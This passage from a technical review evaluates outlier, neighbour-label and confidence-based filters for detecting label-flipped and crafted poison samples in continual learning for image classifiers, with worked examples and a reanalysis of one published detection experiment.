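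An attacker can also disturb the whole t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and adding one point at the overall mean destroyed both clusters on the map. Standard t-SNE also has no formula for placing a new sample on an existing map, so the defender has to recalculate the map for each task. However, the proof covers only a single outlier, and a group of similar flipped samples may form a separate cluster that is easy to remove. One filter caught most flipped digits on a t-SNE map, so t-SNE is a poor default but can sometimes work.

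### Four outlier scores

The simplest score is the $\ell_2$ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, between a sample and the centroid of its class. If $n_y$ samples carry the label $y$, then

$$c_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\phi(x_i), \qquad s(x_i, y_i) = \|\phi(x_i) - c_{y_i}\|_2 .$$

This filter works best if each class forms one roughly round cloud. If a class consists of two groups, such as birds in flight and birds on branches, the centroid lies closer to the larger group, and the filter tends to discard the smaller one. The distance to the centroid also treats all dimensions equally. Koh and colleagues test an alternative, the slab score, which measures distance only along the line between the centroids of two classes, assuming that other directions don't matter.

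A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can draw a more flexible boundary. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, set out to find a simple region outside which a preset share $\nu$ of the data should fall. The method needs no examples of poison. It calculates

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k\bigl(\phi(x_i), \phi(x)\bigr) - \rho, \qquad k(u,v) = \exp\bigl(-\gamma\|u-v\|^2\bigr),$$

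where the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $\rho$ come from an optimisation on the incoming data. The function $k$ is close to one for near neighbours and close to zero for distant samples, so $f(x)$ is high where there are many weighted samples nearby. A negative value puts the sample outside the region, and $-f(x)$ can serve as the outlier score.

The weights add to one, and none can exceed $1/(\nu n)$ for $n$ samples. As the online textbook chapter *One-Class SVM and Boundary-Based Anomaly Detection* explains, this cap limits the number of outliers because every sample outside the boundary has the maximum weight. With 1,000 samples and $\nu = 0.05$, the maximum weight is 0.02, so at most 50 samples can lie outside. A defender can therefore match $\nu$ to the removal budget. Peri and colleagues used $\nu = 0.01$ and fitted a separate boundary for each class.

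The one-class SVM assumes that normal samples fill one or more fairly dense regions and that outliers lie in the sparse space around them. The result depends a good deal on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is too large, each training sample forms its own small region, and when it is too small, one smooth boundary surrounds everything.

Isolation Forest relies on random cuts. Liu, Ting and Zhou, in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, start from the observation that anomalies are "few and different", so a few cuts should be enough to separate one from the rest. The algorithm builds each tree as follows:

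1. Draw a random subsample of the data, commonly 256 samples.
2. Pick one coordinate at random, and a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values in the group.
3. Split the group at the cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part until every sample is alone, the samples in a part are identical, or the tree reaches a height limit.

The number of cuts between the root of the tree and a sample is its path length $h(x)$, with a correction for samples that the tree did not fully separate. The score averages path lengths over many trees:

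$$s(x) = 2^{-\overline{h(x)}/c(m)}, \qquad c(m) = 2\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\frac{1}{j} - \frac{2(m-1)}{m},$$

where $m$ is the size of the subsample and $c(m)$ the average path length expected for it. For 256 samples, $c(m)$ is about 10.2. A sample that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44.

Isolation Forest calculates no distances or densities, although Liu and Ditzler describe it as using the distance between a sample and the rest. It works best when an outlier has an extreme value in at least a few coordinates, which a small change spread across hundreds of coordinates may not produce. Subsampling helps when many outliers lie close together and would otherwise hide each other, because at a poisoning rate of 1% a subsample of 256 contains only two or three poisoned samples on average.

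Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares how crowded a sample's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, $d(x,o)$ the distance between $x$ and a neighbour $o$, and $d_k(o)$ the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The calculation has three parts:

$$r_k(x,o) = \max\{d_k(o),\, d(x,o)\},$$

$$\text{density}_k(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} r_k(x,o)\right)^{-1},$$

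$$\text{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\text{density}_k(o)}{\text{density}_k(x)} .$$

The maximum in the first line keeps tiny distances from producing enormous densities. An ordinary sample has an LOF near 1, and a sample whose surroundings are much sparser than its neighbours' has a higher LOF. Because LOF compares each sample only with its neighbours, it can handle a dense class and a sparse class in the same dataset. It assumes that outliers do not have enough similar outliers around them to look like a normal group.

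Of the four, only the centroid score necessarily uses the label. The defender can fit the others to each class separately, as Peri and colleagues did with the one-class SVM, or to the whole task. When fitted to the whole task, they do not use the labels, so they can detect only foreign images, not labelling errors within the task.

### The centroid score by hand

Suppose a task contains images of the digits 0 and 1, and six of its samples, A to F, arrive with the label 1. The extractor maps each sample to two numbers. A to D are clean, although D is an unusual way of writing a 1. The attacker crafted E by moving it from $(1.8, 0.8)$ to $(2, 1)$ in feature space. F is a 0 from an earlier task with its label flipped to 1.

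The six horizontal coordinates add up to $1+3+1+3+2+8 = 18$ and the vertical ones to $1+1+2+5+1+8 = 18$, so the centroid of all the samples labelled 1 is $(3, 3)$. F is at $(8, 8)$, so its score is $\sqrt{5^2+5^2} = 7.07$. The table also gives the distance to the centroid of the five real 1s, which is $(2, 2)$, and the LOF for $k = 2$.

| Sample | Position | Distance to centroid of all six | Distance to centroid of real 1s | LOF |
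|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.90 |
| B, clean | (3, 1) | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| C, clean | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| D, clean but unusual | (3, 5) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 2.84 |
| E, crafted | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| F, flipped | (8, 8) | 7.07 | 8.49 | 3.35 |

All three scores rank the flipped sample first, and none makes the crafted sample stand out. Against a fixed centroid, moving a sample can change its score by at most the distance moved, and E moved only 0.28. The move even lowered E's score against $(3, 3)$, from 2.51 to 2.24. E started on the far side of the centroid from the old 0s, so pushing it towards them also brought it closer to the middle of its own class.

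By pulling on the centroid, the flipped sample also distorts the scores of clean samples. Measured from $(3, 3)$, the ordinary sample A has the second-highest score, and the unusual sample D ties for the lowest. Measured from $(2, 2)$, D has the second-highest score.

Suppose the attacker adds two more flipped samples next to F, at $(8, 9)$ and $(9, 8)$. They become F's nearest neighbours, and its LOF falls from 3.35 to 1.17, so D now has the highest LOF, still at 2.84. The centroid moves to about $(4.4, 4.4)$, but the three flipped samples still have the highest centroid scores, from 5.1 to 5.9, with A next at 4.8. Koh and colleagues likewise find that filters based on nearest neighbours are very sensitive to a few points placed close together, while a centroid shifts only gradually. The usual remedy for LOF is a larger $k$, but if 100 similar flipped samples arrive together, $k$ may have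 to exceed 100.

### When the supplied labels may be wrong

Liu and Ditzler define the centroid as the average of all samples that a "true labeling function" assigns to a class. Defenders don't have such a function. If they did, they could compare the function's output with the supplied labels and remove every flipped sample without calculating distances.

Their definition also doesn't specify which centroid a flipped sample is compared with. It could be the true centroid of the class whose label the sample carries. In the example, F is then 8.49 from the centroid of the real 1s and easy to catch. It could also be the centroid of the sample's true class. If the real 0s have their centroid at $(7, 8)$, F is then only 1 unit away and looks normal. The second reading would be even stranger in the Split CIFAR-10 test, where the flipped samples were aeroplanes and cars inserted into a task of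 birds and cats. The flipped aeroplanes would have formed their own class, and the filter would have measured each one's distance from their average.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) uses the term "oracle" for a defender with this kind of knowledge, which no real defender could have. Oracles are useful in theory because an attack that beats one is a serious concern. However, a detection rate that depends on true labels may be higher than a real defender could achieve.

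With supplied labels, the flipped samples help determine the average they are compared with. Let $q$ be the share of the samples labelled $y$ that are flipped, $\bar f$ the average position of those flipped samples and $m$ the average position of the correctly labelled ones. Then

$$c_y = (1-q)\,m + q\,\bar f, \qquad \|\bar f - c_y\| = (1-q)\,\|\bar f - m\|, \qquad \|m - c_y\| = q\,\|\bar f - m\| .$$

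In the example, $q$ is one sixth, which reduces F's distance from 8.49 to 7.07. At $q = 1\%$ the effect is negligible. At $q = 50\%$ the centroid lies halfway between the two groups, and above that the filter would tend to discard the clean samples first. Peri and colleagues warn that poison can move the centroid when a class is small. In one of their experiments, five poisoned images made up a tenth of a class of 50.

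A defender can reduce this problem by using the median of each coordinate instead of the mean. In the example the median is $(2.5, 1.5)$, so F is 8.5 away and D returns to second place. The defender can also calculate the centroid from trusted data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) builds the filter from a clean initial dataset that it assumes the attacker cannot alter. This suits streams whose classes stay the same and change little. When a task brings new classes, the old data can't provide centroids for them, and someone would have to verify a few samples of each new class by hand.

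### Detection rate, precision and the removal budget

The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. In the six-sample example, which has two poisoned samples, removing only the sample with the highest centroid score catches F, for a detection rate of 50% and a precision of 100%. Removing the two highest-scoring samples also discards A, which is clean, so precision falls to 50% while the detection rate stays at 50%.

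Write $p$ for the share of incoming data that is poisoned, $b$ for the budget and $R$ for the detection rate. If the filter uses its whole budget, the other quantities follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rp}{b}, \qquad R \le \min\left(1, \frac{b}{p}\right), \qquad \text{poisoned share after filtering} = \frac{(1-R)\,p}{1-b} .$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming samples are poisoned and the budget is 5%, so the filter removes 500 samples. If 80 of those are poisoned, the detection rate is 80%, precision is 16%, and the learner loses 420 clean samples. The remaining 20 poisoned samples make up 0.21% of the filtered data. The smallest share for which Liu and Ditzler report damage is 1%, so 0.21% may or may not be harmless.

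A detection rate means little without the budget. A filter that discards $b$% of the samples at random catches $b$% of the poison on average, and its precision equals the poisoned share. This is the chance line. A detection rate of 5% is therefore worthless at a budget of 5%, but five times better than chance at a budget of 1%. Peri and colleagues included random removal as a control. It caught 84 of 800 poisoned samples under one attack and 47 of 510 under another, or 10.5% and 9.2%, close to what chance predicts for the 10% removal given in their results. (Their description of the method gives 1% for the first attack, which doesn't fit the number caught.)

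In a small test, a filter can beat chance by luck. With 50 poisoned samples and a 5% removal budget, random selection catches 2.5 on average but catches six or more about 4% of the time. A filter can also do worse than chance, for example if the attacker crafts poison from the most typical images of a class.

The defender has to choose the budget without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. If the budget is below the poisoned share, some poison will remain. If it is well above, precision will be low. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the data and tried budgets from 1% to 5%. A perfect filter could have caught all the poison at each budget, but its precision at 5% would have been only 20%. A fixed budget also removes clean data from every task, including those without poison, and the clean samples removed tend to be the rare ones that may be most useful to the learner.

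A reasonable starting point for the share of samples to remove is the largest share that an untrusted supplier could have contributed, if the learner can tolerate losing that much data. The defender can estimate the effect on accuracy by filtering a trusted task at several removal rates and measuring the accuracy of the resulting models. A gap in the sorted scores, such as the one between 7.07 and 2.83 in the example, also helps, but crafted samples may leave no gap.

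The defender must also decide whether to apply the budget to each class or to the whole task. Koh et al. and Peri et al. remove a fixed share of each class. This keeps a naturally varied class from losing most of its samples, but an attacker can exploit it by giving all the flipped samples the same label. Suppose a task has ten classes of 990 clean samples each, plus 100 flipped samples that all carry one label. That class now has 1,090 samples, and a 5% budget for each class removes 54 of them, so even a perfect ranking would miss 46 of the flipped samples. A 5% budget for the whole task would be 500 samples, enough to remove all 100.

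## How many flipped and crafted samples outlier filters caught

The only detection rates for these filters on label-flipped and PACOL samples seem to come from one experiment in the PACOL paper, which Liu and Ditzler published in November 2023. A year earlier, the same two people (with the first author's name spelled "Li") had said crafted samples were hard to detect, but they based this on a t-SNE plot and didn't run a filter.

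No later paper appears to have repeated the experiment. Pawlak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several kinds of defence could be adapted to continual learning, but nobody had evaluated them there. Their own defence tests whole tasks, and Hu and Duan discard whole tasks rather than single samples. The evidence on filtering single samples therefore comes from one team's work with small images and small networks.

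### The experiment

Liu and Ditzler used two datasets. The first contained only the digits 0 and 1 from Rotation MNIST. They targeted the first task by adding poison to the fifth, whose digits have a different rotation. The second was a subset of Split CIFAR-10. They again targeted the first task, aeroplanes and cars, this time by adding poison to the second, birds and cats.

In each case, Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the later task's data, once with label-flipped samples and once with crafted ones. They computed the four outlier scores on raw pixels, features and a t-SNE map, with removal budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%. This gave 240 detection rates, which they call success rates.

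The reported percentages fit ten runs with 126 poisoned digits or 100 poisoned photographs in each. These counts are plausible because they are about 1% of the 12,665 MNIST training images of 0s and 1s and of the 10,000 training images in two CIFAR-10 classes. The paper doesn't state the number of runs or poisoned images. It also leaves out the SVM's kernel, the number of neighbours for Local Outlier Factor (LOF) and how much the attacker knew about the model in this test.

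The digit test is easy because it uses only 0s and 1s, which look about as different as two digits can, so a flipped 0 is always labelled as a digit it looks nothing like. With all ten digits, some flipped samples would be given the label of a similar digit, such as a 4 labelled 9, and would probably be harder to find.

The features came from the model trained on the first task. That model was three tasks out of date for the digits, but it was the latest one available for the photographs before the poisoned task arrived. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well old features work on photographs, where using old features would probably matter more.

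The table gives the percentage of poisoned samples that each filter caught. The first number in each cell is for a 1% budget and the second for a 5% budget.

| Score and representation | Flipped digits | Crafted digits | Flipped photographs | Crafted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (expected) | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Centroid, pixels | 58.6 / 98.5 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 2.0 / 10.3 | 0.9 / 3.9 |
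| Centroid, features | 53.9 / 96.4 | 1.6 / 7.9 | 32.7 / 57.6 | 0.8 / 4.5 |
| Centroid, t-SNE | 57.0 / 64.4 | 1.3 / 7.9 | 2.0 / 9.4 | 0.0 / 4.0 |
| One-class SVM, pixels | 49.1 / 67.1 | 14.3 / 17.9 | 37.4 / 52.5 | 9.0 / 16.9 |
| One-class SVM, features | 43.2 / 66.0 | 13.6 / 18.2 | 24.3 / 52.9 | 33.7 / 57.7 |
| One-class SVM, t-SNE | 11.6 / 17.5 | 7.0 / 13.1 | 10.9 / 17.9 | 0.0 / 2.3 |
| Isolation Forest, pixels | 51.2 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 6.6 | 2.6 / 11.6 | 0.0 / 4.0 |
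| Isolation Forest, features | 48.1 / 81.7 | 0.0 / 6.8 | 31.3 / 59.4 | 0.5 / 2.6 |
| Isolation Forest, t-SNE | 91.3 / 98.4 | 1.5 / 7.6 | 1.5 / 10.3 | 0.0 / 3.7 |
| LOF, pixels | 10.7 / 19.2 | 0.1 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 16.3 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| LOF, features | 15.5 / 29.8 | 0.2 / 7.6 | 5.3 / 16.5 | 0.2 / 2.9 |
| LOF, t-SNE | 24.4 / 33.1 | 0.8 / 6.4 | 2.5 / 10.1 | 0.0 / 4.0 |

### Flipped samples

On the digits, every filter caught flipped samples far more often than chance. The centroid filter on pixels caught 58.6% of them at a 1% budget and 98.5% at 5%, about 59 and 20 times the chance rate. It did slightly worse on features, so a trained network didn't help this filter on such simple images. These figures may be somewhat too high if the centroids were computed from true labels, as the paper's definition suggests.

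Isolation Forest on the t-SNE map had the best result at the smallest budget, catching 91.3% of the flipped digits. These digits probably formed a small, isolated cluster on the map, which a few random cuts can separate from everything else. Such a cluster could also explain why LOF caught only 24.4% of them on the same kind of map, since each flipped sample's nearest neighbours would have been other flipped samples.

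The filters that caught the most flipped digits caught few flipped photographs. At a 1% budget, Isolation Forest on t-SNE caught 91.3% of the flipped digits but 1.5% of the flipped photographs, and the centroid filter on pixels caught 58.6% and 2.0%. Even at a 5% budget, each caught only 10.3% of the flipped photographs, about twice the chance rate.

Features worked much better on photographs. At a 5% budget, the centroid filter caught 57.6% of the flipped samples and Isolation Forest caught 59.4%. The difference is too small to matter, since the reported uncertainty is about 1.4 points for each. Both may do worse when the target task differs from the one the feature extractor learned.

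A larger budget would probably not catch all the remaining flipped photographs. As the budget rose in steps of one percentage point, the centroid filter on features caught 32.7%, 45.0%, 50.8%, 54.9% and 57.6% of them. The last step added less than three points. Many of the flipped photographs apparently lay well inside the range of ordinary birds and cats.

LOF did poorly throughout. It never caught more than a third of the flipped samples, and on photographs it reached two to three times the chance rate at a 5% budget. Liu and Ditzler also conclude that it never performed well.

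### Crafted samples

Apart from the SVM, the filters caught crafted samples about as often as random removal would. At a 5% budget, the other nine combinations of score and representation caught 6.4% to 7.9% of the crafted digits and 2.0% to 4.5% of the crafted photographs. Some matched chance almost exactly, such as the centroid filter on photograph pixels, which caught 0.9% at a 1% budget and 1.9% at a 2% budget.

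The digit results are slightly above 5%, but this is weak evidence that the filters detected anything. The centroid filter caught 7.8% of the crafted digits, or about ten of 126. Random removal would catch 6.3 on average, and would catch ten or more about one time in ten.

The ten runs don't look independent, so they are weaker evidence against luck than ten runs would normally be. At a 1% budget, the centroid filter on pixels caught two of the 126 crafted digits in almost every run. It caught five at 3% and seven at 4%, with similarly little variation. If each run had used new images, the counts at the larger budgets would typically have varied by about two. The runs probably reused the same crafted images, in which case ten runs provide little more evidence than one. The counts for flipped samples, however, vary about as much as independent draws would.

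The same caution applies to results below chance. Isolation Forest on features caught only 2.6% of the crafted photographs at a 5% budget. The crafting may have made these images look more typical than average, or the 100 images may have happened to include few unusual ones to begin with.

Filters have caught other crafted samples more easily on fixed datasets. Peri and colleagues tested feature collision, an attack that alters an image until its features resemble those of a chosen image from another class. Their centroid filter caught 395 of 800 such samples on CIFAR-10 while removing only 1% of the clean images. Feature collision has to move an image towards another class in feature space, where the filter measures distance. PACOL only has to match a gradient, so it can leave an image closer to its own class. Peri and colleagues also trained their network on clean data first, which probably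 produced better features.

Even on a fixed dataset, a filter may have to remove many samples to catch every crafted one. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) presents an attack designed to work on networks the attacker has not seen. With five poisoned samples, the attack survived the centroid filter better than an older attack as long as the filter removed less than a tenth of each class. The filter had to remove 50 samples to stop the attacks completely.

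### What the filters remove from 10,000 samples

The CIFAR-10 test had about 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. The next table applies the detection rates to a task of this size, assuming the filter uses its whole budget. The last column gives the number of poisoned samples left and their share of the filtered data.

| Poison and filter | Budget | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Precision | Poisoned left |
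|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped digits, centroid on pixels | 1% | 59 | 41 | 59% | 41 (0.42%) |
| Flipped digits, centroid on pixels | 5% | 98 | 402 | 20% | 2 (0.02%) |
| Flipped digits, Isolation Forest on t-SNE | 1% | 91 | 9 | 91% | 9 (0.09%) |
| Flipped photographs, centroid on features | 1% | 33 | 67 | 33% | 67 (0.68%) |
| Flipped photographs, centroid on features | 5% | 58 | 442 | 12% | 42 (0.45%) |
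| Crafted digits, centroid on pixels | 5% | 8 | 492 | 1.6% | 92 (0.97%) |
| Crafted photographs, Isolation Forest on features | 5% | 3 | 497 | 0.5% | 97 (1.03%) |
| Any poison, random removal | 5% | 5 | 495 | 1% | 95 (1.00%) |

For flipped digits, the 5% budget seems reasonable, since the filter discards about 4% of the clean data and leaves only two flipped samples. But the first hundred samples that the centroid filter removes include 59 flipped ones, and the next four hundreds include only 19, 11, 7 and 3. The last hundred therefore discards 97 clean samples to remove three flipped ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage three flipped samples can do, which nobody has measured.

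With the same removal budget, the filters do almost nothing against crafted samples. The centroid filter removes 492 clean digits and eight crafted ones, so the poisoned share falls only from 1% to 0.97%. Isolation Forest slightly raises the poisoned share of the photographs because it removes clean images at a higher rate than crafted ones.

A defender who filters both kinds of poison with one setting also cannot tell how well the filter worked from the number of samples it removed. The filter discards 500 whether it catches 98 poisoned ones or three. Someone would have to inspect some of the discarded images. Flipped samples would be easy to recognise, but crafted ones look like ordinary birds and cats.

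### The one-class SVM exception

The one-class SVM is the only filter that caught crafted samples clearly more often than chance. On photograph features, it caught 33.7% of them at a 1% budget and 57.7% at 5%. It caught fewer of the flipped samples, 24.3% and 52.9%, which were supposed to be easier to catch. Liu and Ditzler call the result surprising but don't explain it.

If the SVM removed exactly the percentage of samples it was set to remove, the 5% setting would discard 58 crafted photographs and 442 clean ones from a task of 10,000 samples. The 1% setting would be more selective, discarding 34 crafted photographs and only 66 clean ones.

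But the digit results give some reason to doubt that the budget was enforced. On pixels, the SVM caught 49.1% of the flipped digits at budgets of 1% and 2%, 49.2% at 3% and 65.6% at 4%. In a task of 10,000 samples, raising the budget from 1% to 3% should remove another 200. A random choice of 200 would contain about one of the remaining flipped samples, and a useful ranking should do better. The SVM caught almost none in those 200, then 16 in the next 100. The centroid filter's gains were large at first and smaller later, as expected.

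The setting $\nu$ may explain this. It sets an upper limit on the share of samples outside the SVM's boundary. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a default of 0.5. A filter that uses this default and removes every sample outside the boundary may discard up to half the data. Liu and Ditzler don't report their value of $\nu$ or the software they used.

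Some of these detection rates could have come from a filter that removed far too many images. On photograph features, the rates for flipped and crafted samples stay close together as the budget grows: 35.7% and 38.9% at 2%, 43.9% and 47.2% at 3%, and 50.4% and 50.6% at 4%. A filter that discarded half of all images at random would catch about half of each kind. On the t-SNE map, however, the SVM caught none of the crafted photographs at a 1% budget and only 2.3% at 5%, so it is very unlikely to have discarded half of the data there. The paper doesn't report how many clean images were removed in each test, which would settle the question.

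Peri and colleagues reported that their SVM caught 168 of 800 feature-collision samples (21%) while removing 1% of the clean images. An SVM that removes few images can therefore catch far more crafted samples than random removal would. In the same test, however, the centroid filter caught more than twice as many as the SVM, although the SVM caught more on Split CIFAR-10.

If the SVM's success was real, the length of the feature vectors might explain it. Liu and Ditzler describe the SVM as placing a boundary as far as possible from the origin, the point where all features are zero. With a linear kernel, such a boundary tends to reject samples with weak activations. These samples can be close to their class centroid and have no extreme values in any coordinate, so the other scores could miss them.

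PACOL's choice of gradient distance makes this explanation somewhat more plausible. On photographs, it matched gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so a crafted image with weak features could still match well. On digits, it used the squared distance, and the SVM caught at most 18.2% of the crafted samples. The explanation is still speculative, because the paper does not give the SVM's kernel and nobody seems to have measured the features. Comparing the lengths of the feature vectors of crafted and clean images would be an easy way to test it.

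The exception also matters less because the crafted photographs did little harm in the main experiments on Split CIFAR-10. There, 1% crafted samples lowered the generative-replay learner's score on the target task by 1.4 points, and 5% lowered it by 2.7. The margins of error for the 1% result, 0.6 and 0.9 points, are nearly large enough to account for the drop. Those experiments poisoned the fourth and fifth tasks, whereas the filter test poisoned the second, so the harm done by the images in the filter test is unknown.

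The SVM was less effective on the digit benchmarks, where crafted samples did more damage. It caught fewer than a fifth of the crafted samples on the two-digit version of Rotation MNIST. Liu and Ditzler did not run the filters on Split MNIST, where the damage was greatest. A defender can try an SVM as an additional filter, but should first count how many clean samples it removes from a trusted task.

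### Accuracy after filtering

Liu and Ditzler counted the poisoned samples that each filter removed, but did not report the accuracy of a learner trained on the remaining data. It is therefore unclear how much of the target task's accuracy the filters would have preserved, since removing half of the poisoned samples does not necessarily prevent half of the accuracy loss.

The accuracies without filtering suggest that the benefit of removing only some of the poison depends on the learner. For generative replay on the full Rotation MNIST benchmark, 1% of flipped samples did more than half as much damage as 5%, so partial removal may leave much of the harm. EWC lost little accuracy at 1% but far more at 3%, so a filter that reduced the poison from 3% to 1% could prevent most of the loss.

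Losing the 402 clean digits in the example could also lower accuracy on the current task. A fair test would train the learner on four versions of the data: clean, clean and filtered, poisoned, and poisoned and filtered. Comparing the first two would show how much accuracy filtering loses on clean data, and comparing the last two would show how much it recovers on poisoned data.

The networks in these experiments were also small. Liu and Ditzler classified digits with simple convolutional networks and photographs with ResNet20, a compact image classifier. A large model trained beforehand on varied images might separate birds from aeroplanes much better than a network that has learned only those two classes. Filters applied to its features could then catch more flipped samples, though not necessarily more crafted ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on such a model.

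Liu and Ditzler chose the flipped samples at random and crafted the others without regard to their outlier scores. An attacker who could run the same filter in advance could discard the samples it would catch. On photographs, about 42% of the flipped samples passed the centroid filter on features at a 5% budget, so the attacker would need to try about 240 images to find 100 that pass. On digits, only 1.5% passed the pixel version, so finding 100 would take about 6,600 images.

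## Filters that use the label, the loss or the gradient of each sample

Crafted samples lie so close to clean ones that most outlier filters miss them. A defender can also check the labels of similar samples, the probability that the current model gives to a sample's label, and how training on the sample would change the model. Researchers have built filters that use each of these, mostly for fixed datasets or for streams whose classes stay the same. Only one such filter, from September 2026, seems to have been tested on a sequence of tasks, and it targets backdoor triggers.

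### Agreement with the nearest neighbours

A flipped label usually differs from the labels of similar samples. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, use this to correct labels:

1. Find the $k$ nearest neighbours of a sample in the training data.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of neighbours that carry it.
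3. If that share is at least $\eta$, give the sample this label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The tests used linear classifiers, each trained on only 100 breast-cancer records, e-mails, or images of the digits 1 and 7. The attacker flipped the labels that raised the error most. With 20% of labels flipped, the error grew by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer records, 4.5 on the e-mails and 6.0 on the digits. Relabelling brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer records and e-mails, and to slightly above it on the digits. On clean data, relabelling raised the error a little.

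These tests used a threshold of $\eta = 0.5$. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the votes, so every sample met the threshold and took its neighbours' majority label. Higher thresholds corrected fewer flipped labels. The defender also needed 100 trusted validation samples to choose $k$.

Peri and colleagues drop a sample, rather than relabel it, if its label is not the most common one among its neighbours in feature space. On CIFAR-10, their filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision samples and removed 0.6% of the clean images. Against a second attack, which surrounds one target image with poison in feature space, it caught all 510 poisoned samples and removed 4.3% of the clean images.

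Gradient matching is harder for this filter to detect because it needn't move images towards another class in feature space. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against a gradient-matching attack that aims to get a single test image misclassified. The attack's success rate fell only from 25% to 21%, and training took almost two and a half hours instead of 15 minutes. This result is probably a better guide to how the filter would perform against PACOL than the near-perfect results on the other attacks, although PACOL targets a whole task rather than one image.

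None of these tests involved continual learning, where even flipped samples become harder for the method to handle. In the experiments on 1s and 7s, a flipped 1 still had plenty of correctly labelled 1s around it. A 0 inserted into a task of 8s and 9s has no correctly labelled 0s around it, so relabelling can only make it an 8 or a 9, and both are wrong. Dropping samples whose labels disagree with their neighbours isn't much better. If the attacker picks one of the two labels at random, about half of the flipped 0s will match the more common label nearby, so they will be kept.

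A clean replay memory could supply the missing neighbours. Suppose it holds 250 images of each of the eight old digits, and the new task has 12,000 images. If 1% of the new images are 0s and 1s with flipped labels, about 60 are 0s, 30 under each false label, compared with 250 correctly labelled 0s in the memory. The 0s under one false label would outnumber the correctly labelled ones only if the attacker poisoned more than about 8% of the task, or 4% if all the flipped 0s had the same label.

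This makes $k$ hard to choose. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class, which would be 6,000 to 12,000 here, but a neighbourhood that large would consist mostly of 8s and 9s. They found that the filter became less reliable when the target class had fewer than 70% as many samples as the others, and the stored 0s have 4%. In their tests, copying the small class's samples until the classes were equal restored near-perfect protection. Here that would mean 24 copies of each stored image, and in a stream the copies would also outvote any clean new image that resembles an old digit.

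### The model's confidence in the label

In 2019, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, proposed a cheaper rule. When a sample $(x, y)$ arrives, the defender runs it through the current model and rejects it if

$$p(y \mid x) < \beta .$$

The rule needs one prediction per sample and no stored data. The test used MNIST and a logistic-regression model that learned from batches of 32 images. During the attack, about 10% of the data was poisoned. Each poisoned sample had a fixed label and an input optimised to make the model confuse 6s with 9s. Without a defence, the error between these two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rule prevented the rise completely and did no harm when there was no attack.

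All ten digits were present from the start of that experiment, and the rule assumes that the model has already reached a fairly stable state. Neither holds when a task brings new classes. Take a model with ten outputs that has learned the digits 0 to 7. During that training, 8 and 9 were never the right answer, so the model has learned to give them low scores. Suppose that an honest 8 arrives that looks somewhat like a 3. The model gives it a score of 5 for the digit 3, 3 for the digit 5, 0 for the other six old digits and −3 for both new ones. The probability of its correct label is

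$$p(8 \mid x) = \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{5} + e^{3} + 6e^{0} + 2e^{-3}} \approx 0.0003 .$$

For comparison, the model easily recognises an image of a 0 as a 0 when the attacker has labelled it 8. It gives the image a score of 8 for the digit 0, zero for each of the other old digits and −3 for each new one.

| Image | Given label | Probability of given label | Loss | Most probable old digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
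| Honest 8 | 8 | 0.0003 | 8.2 | 3, with 0.85 |
| Flipped 0 | 8 | 0.00002 | 11.0 | 0, with 0.998 |

Both are far below 0.1, so the rule rejects both samples. If the learner adds outputs for the new digits with a neutral score of 0, the clean 8 still gets a probability of only 0.006. With 100 classes, the rule would reject every sample even if the model gave all classes the same probability, because each would get 0.01.

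A rejected sample doesn't change the model, so the rule rejects the next 8 too, and the model never learns the class. Collinge and colleagues warn that a high $\beta$ makes it harder to adapt to gradual drift, but the rule can stop the model from learning new classes altogether. Switching the rule off until the model knows the new classes would give an attacker a period without any filter.

A defender could reverse the rule and reject a sample when the model is very confident that it belongs to an old class. In the example, a limit of 0.95 would reject the flipped 0 and accept the clean 8. This works only while the model still recognises the old class, and it will also reject some clean images.

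Neither version is likely to help much against crafted samples, because their labels are correct. Yang and colleagues tried dropping the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training on data with gradient-matching poison. This removed mostly clean data and left many of the poisoned samples. Preferring samples with a low loss is more useful against wrong labels, and some continual learners do this when choosing what to store for replay.

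Collinge and colleagues also tested a defence that rejects no samples. It combined a fast-learning classifier with a slow one and moved weight towards whichever did better on 200 clean validation samples. During an attack, the fast classifier's weight fell from 0.92 to 0.08. In continual learning, a legitimate new task could cause the same shift, because a fast learner forgets old tasks quickly, so the validation set would also have to include clean samples of the new task.

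### Measured effect on accuracy

The most direct test of a sample is to train with it and without it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this in 2008 with a method they call Reject On Negative Impact:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool of e-mail.
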